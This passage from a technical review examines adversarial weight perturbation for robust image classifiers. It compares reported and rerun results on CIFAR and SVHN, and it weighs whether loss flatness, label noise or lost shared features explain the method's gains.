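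In 2020 these results placed AWP first on AutoAttack's public leaderboard, with and without additional data. RST, which already trains on extra unlabelled images, gained much less from AWP, 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

Two details weaken the comparison. Wu and colleagues report the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached against each attack, so a method's PGD and AutoAttack figures may come from different checkpoints. They also compare their AutoAttack scores with "leaderboard results", which suggests that other researchers trained the TRADES and MART baselines. A difference of 3.1 points could then include differences in training recipe as well as the effect of AWP. The comparison for plain adversarial training, which shows the smallest gain, is better controlled because Wu and colleagues ran that baseline on their own network after finding that the leaderboard entry used a different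 size.

### The cost in natural accuracy

On the PreAct ResNet-18 under ℓ∞, AWP lowers natural accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.57% to 82.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.33% to 54.19% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the loss of 3.6 points is larger than the gain of 2.6 points in robust accuracy, so the net benefit depends on how the two are weighted. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the average of natural accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Averaging the CIFAR-10 figures the same way, but with PGD-20 in place of AutoAttack, gives 69.2 without AWP and 68.7 with it.

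This cost does not appear everywhere. On SVHN under ℓ∞, natural accuracy rises from 92.18% to 93.85%. Under the ℓ2 bound it rises on all three datasets at the best checkpoint:

| Data, ℓ2 bound | Natural accuracy, plain | Natural accuracy, AWP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.57 | 90.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.65 | 65.07 |
| SVHN | 93.69 | 95.95 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the ℓ2 bound of 128/255 makes the task easier than the ℓ∞ bound does, and that house numbers are simpler than the objects in CIFAR. When robustness is easier to learn, the flatter solution also seems to help on unaltered images, much as SAM does in ordinary training.

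Network size also matters. On WideResNet-34-10, natural accuracy under plain adversarial training fell by only half a point, from 86.07% to 85.57%. It rose from 84.65% to 85.36% with TRADES, and from 84.17% to 84.43% with MART. The 3.6-point loss occurred on a small network under the harder bound. A likely reason is that a network with 11 million weights has less capacity left to fit natural images when it has to resist changes to both its inputs and its weights, though Wu and colleagues did not vary network size on its own to test this.

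### Comparison with standard regularizers

Rice and colleagues had found that the usual methods for reducing overfitting give little benefit beyond early stopping. Wu and colleagues compared four of these methods with AWP on the same PreAct ResNet-18, using the settings Rice and colleagues had tuned. All results are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ PGD-20 attacks.

| Added to adversarial training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Natural, best |
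|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| ℓ1 penalty on weights | 51.95 | 48.76 | 82.77 |
| ℓ2 penalty on weights | 51.60 | 47.37 | 81.05 |
| Cutout | 52.78 | 50.37 | 80.99 |
| Mixup | 52.87 | 49.76 | 78.76 |
| AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |

Each of the four reduces the late decline, and cutout does best, with 50.37% robust accuracy at the end of training. But none of them improves the peak by more than 0.1 points, and the two weight penalties lower it. They also reduce natural accuracy by 2.8 to 6.8 points. AWP's reduction is within that range, and AWP is the only method in the table whose best checkpoint is clearly more robust than that of plain adversarial training.

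Mixup does somewhat better under ℓ2, raising the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 69.15% to 70.11%, though natural accuracy falls by 2.3 points. AWP raises robust accuracy to 72.69% and natural accuracy by 0.6 points. Cutout adds only 0.2 points to the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, and both weight penalties lower it by more than a point.

Wu and colleagues did not deliberately handicap the rival methods, since they used settings that had already done well in a search. The comparison is less fair for ℓ2, because they reused settings from work on the ℓ∞ bound after finding almost the same trends under both. A more thorough search might add a few tenths of a point, which would not change the ranking.

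### Perturbing only the weights

If perturbing the weights alone made networks robust, one could drop the attack on the images and avoid most of the training computation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* by training networks with SAM on unaltered images and then attacking them.

The experiments used a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with SAM radii from 0.1 to 0.4 and results averaged over three runs. The test attacks were much weaker than the standard ones, with an ℓ∞ bound of 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255 and an ℓ2 bound of 32/255 instead of the usual 128/255. The adversarially trained network in the last row was trained on attacks at the usual ℓ∞ bound but tested against the same weak attacks as the others.

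| Training | Natural | PGD-10, ℓ∞ 1/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 |

SAM makes a network noticeably harder to fool with tiny alterations to its inputs, without lowering its natural accuracy. At radius 0.4, it adds 20 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But an attack of 1/255 still lowers that network's accuracy by 38 points, so an attack of 8/255 would probably reduce it to almost zero.

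Adversarial training with a small bound is a more informative comparison because it also preserves most of the natural accuracy. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network has 76.5% natural accuracy and withstands the ℓ2 attack on 11.4% of test images. SAM with radius 0.4 raises these figures to 78.7% and 25.4%. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 bound of 16/255 gives 74.3% and 57.9%. It therefore gains 46.5 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.2 points of natural accuracy, while SAM gains 14 points of robust accuracy with no loss of natural accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when natural accuracy comes first, and their results support that limited use.

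In the same comparison, under the same weak AutoAttack, AWP raised the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained network from 79.5% to 80.1% and that of an ℓ2-trained one from 84.8% to 86.3%. Weight perturbation thus adds about one point to a network already trained on adversarial images, compared with 20 points to a network that was not. Adversarial training seems to already provide most of the robustness to small alterations that weight perturbation can add.

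Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier on artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p, and a small attack cannot change its sign. Another n features are individually weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of ηy for some small η. A small attack can shift these features most of the way to zero, or past it. The quantity of interest is W, the weight on the reliable feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. Within the limits of the model, a larger W means a more robust classifier. For ordinary training,

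$$W=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}$$

Adversarial training with a bound ε < η replaces η with η − ε in the denominator, which multiplies W by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small weight shift of size ε multiplies W by about 1 + 2ε²/3. If η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles W and SAM raises it by 0.7%. Equal values of ε don't make the two perturbations equally strong, because one is in units of the inputs and the other in units of the weights. But SAM's effect grows with the square of ε and adversarial training's does not, so the ranking holds for any small shifts of similar size. The model has no hidden layers, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not carry over directly to deep networks.

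### Do the gains hold in later reruns?

Papers published in 2026 still use AWP as a baseline. For example, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) includes AWP with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. But these baseline results are independent evidence only if the researchers retrained the AWP networks, and many papers copy the numbers from earlier work.

*Robust Alignment* takes the figures in its CIFAR-100 comparison from the original papers and one later collection of results. Two of its tables list AWP with 25.16% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but one gives its natural accuracy as 55.16% and the other as 54.10%. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists AWP's natural accuracy as 81.11%, the same figure that Wu and colleagues reported for their last checkpoint. Because the figures are copied, their agreement with the 2020 results is not additional evidence for AWP.

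Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison in *ExGrad*, training plain and AWP networks as baselines for their own method. They used the same number of epochs, training attack and learning-rate schedule as in 2020. They set γ to 0.01 and trained WideResNet-28-4 and the larger WideResNet-34-10. Each cell gives the result without AWP, then with it.

| Data and network | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
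|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.00, 82.62 | 53.41, 56.48 | 49.12, 51.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.74, 86.13 | 55.21, 58.52 | 51.84, 53.51 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.69, 53.96 | 28.82, 31.28 | 24.42, 25.78 |

Under AutoAttack, the gains from AWP are 1.95, 1.67 and 1.36 points. The spread across repeated runs is 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.67-point gain on WideResNet-34-10 is close to the 1.44 points that Wu and colleagues found with the same architecture in 2020. Ye and colleagues also had no motive to overstate AWP's gains, since their own method has to beat it. The changes in natural accuracy are within the spread of the runs, which fits the earlier finding that wide networks lose little or no natural accuracy with AWP.

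In the rerun, AWP gains 2.5 to 3.3 points under PGD-20, but AutoAttack removes a third to a half of that gain. The reduction comes from the AutoAttack component that pushes each image towards particular wrong classes. Against the component that only raises the cross-entropy loss, as PGD does, AWP still gains 2.6 to 3.1 points. Part of the PGD gain therefore reflects a network that is harder to attack through the cross-entropy loss, and this part disappears under the targeted attack. If the same proportion applied to the PreAct ResNet-18, its gain of 2.6 points at the best checkpoint would be between 1.3 and 1.7 points under AutoAttack.

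Robust accuracy measured only with PGD can be misleading. On WideResNet-34-10, one setting of Ye and colleagues' own method reaches 61.77% under PGD-20, more than three points above AWP, but 52.65% under AutoAttack, almost a point below AWP.

In the same experiments, AWP does more than trade natural accuracy for robustness, which TRADES can do by raising its penalty β. On the smaller network, raising β from 3 to 9 increases TRADES's AutoAttack robustness from 47.51% to 49.88% but lowers its natural accuracy from 84.94% to 82.40%. AWP with the plain adversarial loss reaches 51.07% robustness at 82.62% natural accuracy, which makes it 1.2 points more robust than TRADES at its highest penalty, with about the same natural accuracy.

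## Is flatness the reason it works?

AWP makes the adversarial loss flatter and the network more robust, but the flatness may not cause the robustness. Later measurements confirm that AWP flattens the loss, at least in random directions, and they also show that some flat networks are not very robust. In the largest comparison so far, flatness barely predicted the gap between training and test robustness.

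### Measuring flatness under attack

Wu and colleagues measure flatness by walking away from the trained weights in a straight line. They pick a random direction d in weight space, scale it to the size of the network's weights, and plot

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)$$

against the distance α. A flat network gives a shallow curve and a sharp one gives a steep-sided valley. They repeated this with ten random directions, and the curves had similar shapes.

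Each point on the curve needs a new attack, because images that fool one set of weights usually fool a neighbouring set less well. In a linear classifier, for example, the worst alteration moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction lowers the score for the correct class, and that direction depends on the sign of the value's weight. If a shift in the weights flips some of those signs, the old alteration raises the score at those positions. Reusing old images therefore makes the loss look lower, and the landscape flatter, than it is. Two earlier studies plotted the landscape with one fixed set of attacked images and found no clear link between flatness and the robust generalization gap. Wu and colleagues attribute that result to the reuse of images.

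### The landscape sharpens as the gap opens

With fresh attacks, Wu and colleagues found a link between flatness and the generalization gap. They plotted the landscape every 20 epochs in the PreAct ResNet-18 run described earlier. The curves stayed shallow up to the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then steepened as the gap grew. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, under an ℓ2 bound and with smoother learning-rate schedules.

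*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also reports that TRADES, MART, RST and early stopping all had a smaller robust generalization gap and a flatter weight loss landscape than plain adversarial training, and that methods with smaller gaps had flatter landscapes. None of these methods perturbs the weights, so flatness seemed to be a shared feature of improvements designed for other reasons.

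Early stopping was the exception. It gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest test robustness, because it ends training when the network has fitted only about 60% of the attacked training images. Wu and colleagues conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if the network also fits the attacked training images well.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The comparison was by eye, so the strength of the relationship remained unknown. Many other things change steadily after epoch 103, including the training loss and the network's confidence, so they too would rise or fall with the gap.

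### Random and worst-case directions

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, replaced the plots with numbers. They measured how far the adversarial loss rises when the weights move, either on average over random shifts or under the worst shift:

$$R_{\text{rand}}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho_{\text{test}}(w+v)\big]-\rho_{\text{test}}(w),\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\max_{v}\,\rho_{\text{test}}(w+v)-\rho_{\text{test}}(w)$$

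Here ρ_test is the adversarial loss on test images, and each layer's shift obeys ‖v_l‖ ≤ ξ‖w_l‖, the same kind of limit AWP uses. The random measure is an average over ten shifts, with a fresh attack after each. The worst-case measure uses PGD on the weights and images together, for 20 steps from each of ten starting points. Both measures are rises in loss, so a lower value means a flatter loss landscape.

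The two measures need very different distances. Stutz and colleagues set ξ to 0.5, or half of a layer's norm, for random shifts and to 0.00075 for worst-case ones. In a network with 11 million weights, only about 0.03% of a random shift's length lies along any particular steep direction, so the shift must be much larger to have a visible effect.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with many variants of adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training for some of these variants, converted from the reported error rates.

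| Added to adversarial training | Training robust accuracy, % | Test robust accuracy, % | Rise, random | Rise, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3 | 37.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU activation | 94.4 | 40.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES loss | 84.2 | 43.3 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Label noise | 70.0 | 43.8 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
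| AWP | 56.9 | 45.7 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1 | 46.0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Extra unlabelled data | 56.8 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100%. SiLU is a smooth substitute for ReLU, Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that favours flat regions, and AutoAugment applies strong automatic distortions to the training images. Label noise gives random labels to a fraction of each batch.

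AWP flattens the loss, cutting its rise in random directions from 1.21 to 0.35 and in worst-case directions from 6.48 to 2.68. Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, the rise in random directions had a correlation of 0.85 with the adversarial loss on test images. The correlation was only 0.27 when they measured the flatness of the ordinary loss, on unaltered images. The random and worst-case measures also tracked overfitting within a single run, rising after the first cut in the learning rate, and early stopping gave flatter networks than training to the end.

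The 0.85 is a correlation with loss, though, which doesn't reliably indicate an overfitted network's accuracy. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. The overfitted baseline has a loss of about 4 on attacked test images because it gives confident wrong answers. Lowering that loss to 3 mostly makes the wrong answers less confident. High confidence probably also makes the loss more sensitive to weight shifts, which would raise both quantities and strengthen the correlation. The label smoothing results are consistent with this explanation. Label smoothing nearly halves the rise in loss along random weight directions but adds only 1.6 points of robust accuracy, about the size of the sampling error on the 1,000 test images used.

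Other rows don't fit a simple link between flatness and robustness. The SiLU network is sharper in random directions than the baseline but somewhat more robust. Entropy-SGD gives the flattest network in the table by that measure, but that network is 4.3 points less robust than AWP's.

Flatter networks also tend to fit the training images less closely. The five networks with the smallest rise in random directions withstand between 52% and 70% of attacks on training images, compared with 89% for the baseline. Stutz and colleagues note that the robust methods shrink the gap partly by not fully fitting the attacked training images. Flatness might therefore be a sign that a network has not memorized those images. TRADES is the main evidence in the table against explaining flatness by looser fit alone, because it fits 84% of them and is still much flatter than the baseline.

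### AWP and the worst-case measure

In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, worst-case flatness predicted robustness less well than random flatness, with a correlation of 0.54 instead of 0.85, even though AWP shifts the weights in a worst-case direction. Part of the difference may be noise, because the worst-case measure depends more on the choice of ξ, and retraining the baseline changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1. But variation of that size doesn't explain why AutoAugment and label noise, which don't perturb the weights, have worst-case rises of 0.69 and 0.93 while AWP has 2.68.

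The plots are even harder to reconcile with the original explanation. The AWP network looks flat along random directions but particularly sharp along adversarial ones, even though its measured worst-case rise in loss is less than half the baseline's. This may be because the plots extend to 2.5% of each layer's norm, while the measured rise covers only 0.075%. Stutz and colleagues trained their AWP network with a perturbation size of 1%, and the AWP objective does not penalize high loss beyond that distance. The loss could therefore stay fairly low near the trained weights and climb steeply farther out. If so, AWP produces only a small flat region, and a network's flatness depends on the distance over which it is measured.

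### The rescaling test

Another common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Stutz and colleagues tested whether this eigenvalue is related to robustness by multiplying the weights of all convolutional layers in their trained baseline by 2 or by 0.5. Batch normalization follows each of these layers and cancels the change, so the network's predictions stay essentially the same.

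| Convolutional weights | Robust accuracy, % | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Rise, random | Rise, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 37.2 | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| Unchanged | 37.2 | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Doubled | 37.2 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Doubling the weights makes every valley in the loss twice as wide and leaves its depth unchanged. Curvature depends on depth divided by width squared, so it should fall to a quarter, or 498. Halving the weights should quadruple it to 7960. The measured values are close to both predictions. The Hessian was computed on unaltered images, but the same arithmetic applies to the adversarial loss.

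So the eigenvalue can change sixteenfold while robustness stays the same. It also did not track robustness across methods. The AWP and Entropy-SGD networks are both more robust than the baseline, but the eigenvalue was below the baseline's for AWP (1200) and far above it for Entropy-SGD (5773). Within one training run, the eigenvalue did rise with robust overfitting, and Xu and Zhang's analysis of learning dynamics also tracks curvature during training.

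The two rise measures pass this test because their limit on the shift scales with each layer's weights. But rescaling only part of a layer, such as a single filter, can still change them, as it can AWP's own limit.

Flatness can be changed without changing any prediction, so it cannot be what makes the finished network robust. If it matters, it must do so during training, by steering the weights towards one function rather than another. *Position* (2025), which examines measures of generalization in ordinary training, makes the related argument that a measure should respect the network's symmetries, since otherwise it is hard to tell whether it reflects a cause of generalization.

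### A comparison of 1,344 networks

A correlation across a few dozen networks can depend on which networks the researchers happened to train. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of eight settings, including the architecture, the loss (ordinary training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART), the number of attack steps, the batch size, early stopping, and whether training used AWP. The networks' gaps under PGD-10 ranged from 0 to 70 points.

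They used Kendall's rank correlation, which scores each pair of networks +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The average over all pairs is 1 when the two orderings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated. They computed the measures on training images.

| Measure | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with test robust accuracy |
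|---|---|---|
| Rise in random directions (Stutz and colleagues' measure) | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Rise in worst-case directions, attacked images | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Adversarial loss on training images | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the image | −0.42 | −0.17 |

The first two numbers in the middle column are negative, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness kept the gap small. In the last column, flatter networks had higher test robustness, which is consistent with Stutz and colleagues. Both can hold at once because the collection includes networks with almost no robustness. A network from ordinary training fails on nearly all attacked images in both the training and test sets, so its gap is close to zero, and its adversarial loss is probably sharp. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with an adversarial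 training loss of at most 1.5, the correlations with the gap weakened to −0.15 for random directions and −0.02 for worst-case ones.

Only one flatness measure correlated strongly and positively with the gap, at 0.59. It estimates how far the weights can shift before the network's accuracy on attacked images changes much. Kim and colleagues think the correlation arises because the measure can separate robust networks from non-robust ones.

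Across networks that differed only in whether training used AWP, the rise in loss in worst-case directions had an average correlation of 0.08 with the gap, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The flatter network was therefore hardly more likely than the sharper one to have the smaller gap. Within groups of networks with nearly the same adversarial training loss, the correlation between the gap and the rise was −0.12 for random directions and 0.05 for worst-case ones. Among networks that fit the training images about equally well, flatness barely predicted the size of the gap.

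The image-gradient measure performed best in these groups, at −0.35, and also did well on more than 100 publicly released models. But no measure worked in every setting, and Kim and colleagues warn against calling one model better than another because it scores better on a measure. They acknowledge that they used only residual networks and PGD-10, so a stronger attack might change the results. They also say that methods that aim for flatness can improve robustness even if flatness doesn't predict it. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still describes finding a reliable indicator as a challenge.

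Ordinary training has the same problem. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and none predicted generalization in every setting. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that SAM, whose weight step is nearly the same as AWP's, often improved the network while making its minimum sharper. That result comes from training without attacks, but it shows that a worst-case weight step can help without producing the flatness that motivated it.

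### Memorized noisy labels

Other accounts explain robust overfitting by what the network learns late in training, with the shape of the loss as a side effect. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) attribute it to incorrect labels. An attack on a picture of a cat moves it slightly towards another class, so the correct label might now be "cat" with 90% probability, but adversarial training still uses 100%. If this happens to every image, the effect is like having 10% wrong labels in the training set. A network that keeps fitting such data eventually memorizes the errors.

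They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Apart from a term in ε² and a sampling error, it is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L}$$

where q is the average probability that the given label is right for the unaltered image, L limits how steeply the true class probability changes with the image, and σ_m is the least curvature of that probability. The noise grows with the size of the attack and with the ambiguity of the images. In their experiments, robust overfitting likewise faded at small bounds and on a subset of images that other models classified with confidence. The proof assumes an attacker who knows the true class probabilities, which no real attack does, though they extend the argument to trained classifiers.

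In their most useful experiment, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. The new network overfitted badly with attacks of 16/255, but not on the original images or on images with random noise of 80/255, a level they chose to make the task about as hard as the attacked one. So difficulty alone does not cause the overfitting, and neither does generating a new attack at each step. The experiment is consistent with label noise as the cause but does not prove it, because attacked images differ from noisy ones in more than their labels.

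*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) helps explain why ordinary training suffers less from overfitting. In its experiments, networks that memorized wrong labels quickly lost adversarial robustness, while their error on unaltered test images grew much more slowly.

Stutz and colleagues raised test robustness from 37.2% to 43.8% by deliberately adding label noise, which seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' account. But they drew new random labels for every batch, so the network had no fixed set of errors to memorize, and the noise mainly kept it from becoming too confident. In Dong and colleagues' account, the wrong labels stay with their images throughout training.

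Dong and colleagues suggest that AWP and similar methods work by suppressing label noise. Fitting thousands of individual errors probably requires finely tuned weights, which would mean a narrow valley in the loss landscape. Shifting the weights at every update would disrupt that tuning. In this account, memorization makes the landscape sharp, and AWP would help by making memorization harder.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) also attributes robust overfitting to memorization, but of the images themselves. Its theory describes a network that learns a small safe region around each training image and remains vulnerable elsewhere. The theory concerns flatness over changes to the image, so it provides no direct evidence about flatness over changes to the weights.

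### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that the network discards useful features. Early in adversarial training, it uses features shared by several classes, such as wheels, which separate cars and trucks from animals. Later, when the loss is already low, a wheel in a picture of a car adds to the loss because it raises the score for "truck", which the training label gives zero probability. The network lowers its training loss further by relying on features that belong to a single class, which makes it less robust on new images.

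To measure this, they record how much each internal feature contributes to the score for the correct class on attacked test images, and average the contributions for each class. They then compute the cosine similarity between every two classes and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the sum is at most 90.

| Training bound | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
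|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The similarity score falls by about two thirds at 8/255, and both declines shrink as the bound grows. When a teacher network softened the labels, leaving some probability for related classes, similarity differed little between the best and last checkpoints. Wei and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model with three classes, adversarial training above a certain bound gives shared features no weight, although some weight on them always makes the model more robust.

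As in the flatness studies, though, the evidence from real networks is mostly a correlation over the course of training. The main experiments also don't include AWP, so whether AWP preserves shared features remains open.

Both accounts explain the late decline in robustness better than the higher peak that AWP also brings. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 bound, plain adversarial training lost only 3.2 points of robustness after its best checkpoint, yet AWP raised robustness at the best checkpoint by 3.5 points. The accounts could explain this gain if some harmful memorization began before the peak, which may have happened, since a gap between training and test robustness already exists by then. Otherwise, AWP must do something besides prevent the decline.

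### Separating cause from correlation

In all of these studies, flatness changes together with fit to the training images, confidence and memorization, so none of them isolates the effect of flatness. An experiment could begin to separate these factors by comparing plain and AWP networks at checkpoints with the same adversarial training loss, which the AWP network would reach later. If the AWP network were no more robust on test images at the same loss, its advantage would come from fitting the training images less closely.

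If an advantage remained, researchers could next make the landscape sharper deliberately. They could train some networks to hold ρ(w) at a fixed target while rewarding a larger rise ρ(w+v) − ρ(w), and train others to the same target while penalizing the rise. They would need to fix the norm of every filter, because otherwise training could change the rise just by rescaling the weights. If flatness is a cause, test robustness should fall steadily as the landscape sharpens, but if robustness doesn't change, flatness is a by-product of whatever AWP does to training. Each setting would need several runs, because the worst-case rise changed so much when Stutz and colleagues retrained the same baseline.

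The rival accounts can be tested too. Researchers could train four networks, with and without AWP, on either the original labels or the corrected ones that Dong and colleagues propose, which are based on an adversarially trained network's predictions. If AWP works by preventing the memorization of noisy labels, most of its gain should disappear once the labels are corrected. If the gain is as large as before, AWP does not act on label noise. Measuring Wei and colleagues' similarity score on the same four networks, at equal training loss, would show whether AWP also keeps the features that classes share.

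## Is a worst-case weight perturbation better than a random one?

In adversarial training, AWP's worst-case weight perturbation works much better than random noise, which is simpler and which researchers used first. This is true even though Stutz and colleagues found that flatness in random directions predicted robustness better than flatness in worst-case directions. Random noise barely affects a large network until it is so strong that the network no longer trains well. The methods that do benefit from randomness use it indirectly, through extra terms in the loss.

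### Why a random shift has to be so long

Suppose the weights move by a vector v of length r. For small r, the adversarial loss changes by about g·v + ½vᵀHv, where g is the gradient at w and H is the Hessian. In the worst direction, the slope adds at most r‖g‖ and the curvature at most ½r²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. A random shift is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so its slope term averages zero, and its curvature term is an average over all p directions in weight space:

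$$\max_{\|v\|=r}\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\ \lesssim\ r\|g\|+\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\ \approx\ \tfrac12 r^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{p}$$

The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in p perpendicular directions. The worst-case expression is only an upper bound, because the steepest slope and the greatest curvature usually lie in different directions.

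Suppose a network with 11 million weights is at a minimum of the loss, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in 100 directions and is flat in all the others. A worst-case shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A random shift of the same length raises it by about 0.000005, because almost all of its length goes into flat directions. To match the worst case, the random shift would need a length of 33, about 330 times as long. The difference is larger away from the minimum, because a gradient of norm 1 adds up to 0.1 to the worst-case increase and nothing to the average random increase.

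*Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) reports a similar ratio in ordinary training. A random perturbation needed a radius roughly a hundred times that of a SAM-style perturbation to raise the training loss by a similar amount.

The direction of the weight shift v also affects what the update penalizes. At the shifted weights, the gradient is about g + Hv, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the adversarial loss ρ at w. If v has length r and points along g, this is the gradient of ρ(w) + r‖g‖, a simplified form of AWP's gradient penalty. If v has the same length but a random direction, Hv averages to zero over many batches. This leaves a much smaller term that reduces average curvature by penalizing the trace of H, with coefficient r²/(2p) for a model with p weights. A single random shift per batch therefore mostly adds noise to the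 update.

### Replacing the worst-case shift with noise

Wu and colleagues compared worst-case and random weight perturbations by training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ input bound of 8/255. They varied the perturbation size γ from 0.0001 to 2, so the strongest noise had twice the norm of a layer's weights.

| Effect | Random noise | AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly raises the adversarial loss of a trained network | γ = 1 | γ = 0.005 |
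| Flattens the loss landscape when used in training | γ of 0.6 or more | γ = 0.005 |
| Improves test robustness | Almost no gain up to γ = 0.3, a loss from 0.6 | γ from 0.001 to 0.01 |

Random noise with γ = 1 made the landscape about as flat as AWP did with γ = 0.005, but the network was less robust. The noise made training so difficult that robustness fell severely on the training images, and test robustness fell with it. As with early stopping, a flat landscape did not make up for a poor fit to the attacked training images.

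Long shifts are disruptive because they greatly change the direction of a layer's weights. In a layer with many weights, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the weight vector. Where batch normalization cancels the length of the weights, only their direction matters. Noise with γ = 0.6 turns that direction by about 31 degrees and noise with γ = 1 by 45 degrees, while a shift with γ = 0.005 turns it by 0.3 degrees. A network that still classifies attacked images after a random 31-degree turn in every layer must store much less detail in its weights.

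The experiment used only one architecture, one dataset and a PGD attack. But it tested a wide enough range of γ that it is unlikely to have missed a good setting, unless that setting lies between 0.3 and 0.6 or requires noise that grows during training.

### A Taylor expansion over random weights

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses much weaker noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight. Simply adding noise this weak to the weights during training would have little effect. The method instead works out how the noise changes the network's outputs and adds a penalty for that change.

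Their starting point is TRADES, but they ask for its predictions on the natural image x and the altered image x′ to agree at randomly shifted weights w+u, averaged over the noise u. To avoid computing this average directly, they expand the network's output in powers of u:

$$f_{w+u}(x)\approx f_w(x)+\nabla f_w(x)^{\top}u+\tfrac12\,u^{\top}\nabla^2 f_w(x)\,u$$

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. They then compare the natural and altered images separately for each term:

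$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x),y\big)+\beta\,L\big(f_w(x),f_w(x')\big)+\eta\,L\big(\nabla f_w(x)^{\top}u,\ \nabla f_w(x')^{\top}u\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,L\big(u^{\top}\nabla^2 f_w(x)u,\ u^{\top}\nabla^2 f_w(x')u\big)$$

Here L measures how far two outputs disagree, β is 6, the usual value for TRADES, and η is 0.2. The first two terms are essentially TRADES. The other two compare how the outputs for x and x′ respond when the weights move along u. A network can classify both images alike at w even if a small change in its weights affects the two outputs differently, and the new terms discourage this. If L were the squared distance, the η term would average to η times the noise variance times the squared distance between the two gradients. The attack uses one random draw of u for each batch.

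Jin and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to justify splitting the loss into separate terms, assuming the loss is locally convex. But convexity gives an inequality for averages, and the split needs one for sums, which requires a further property. It is safer to treat the formula as a heuristic and judge it by its results.

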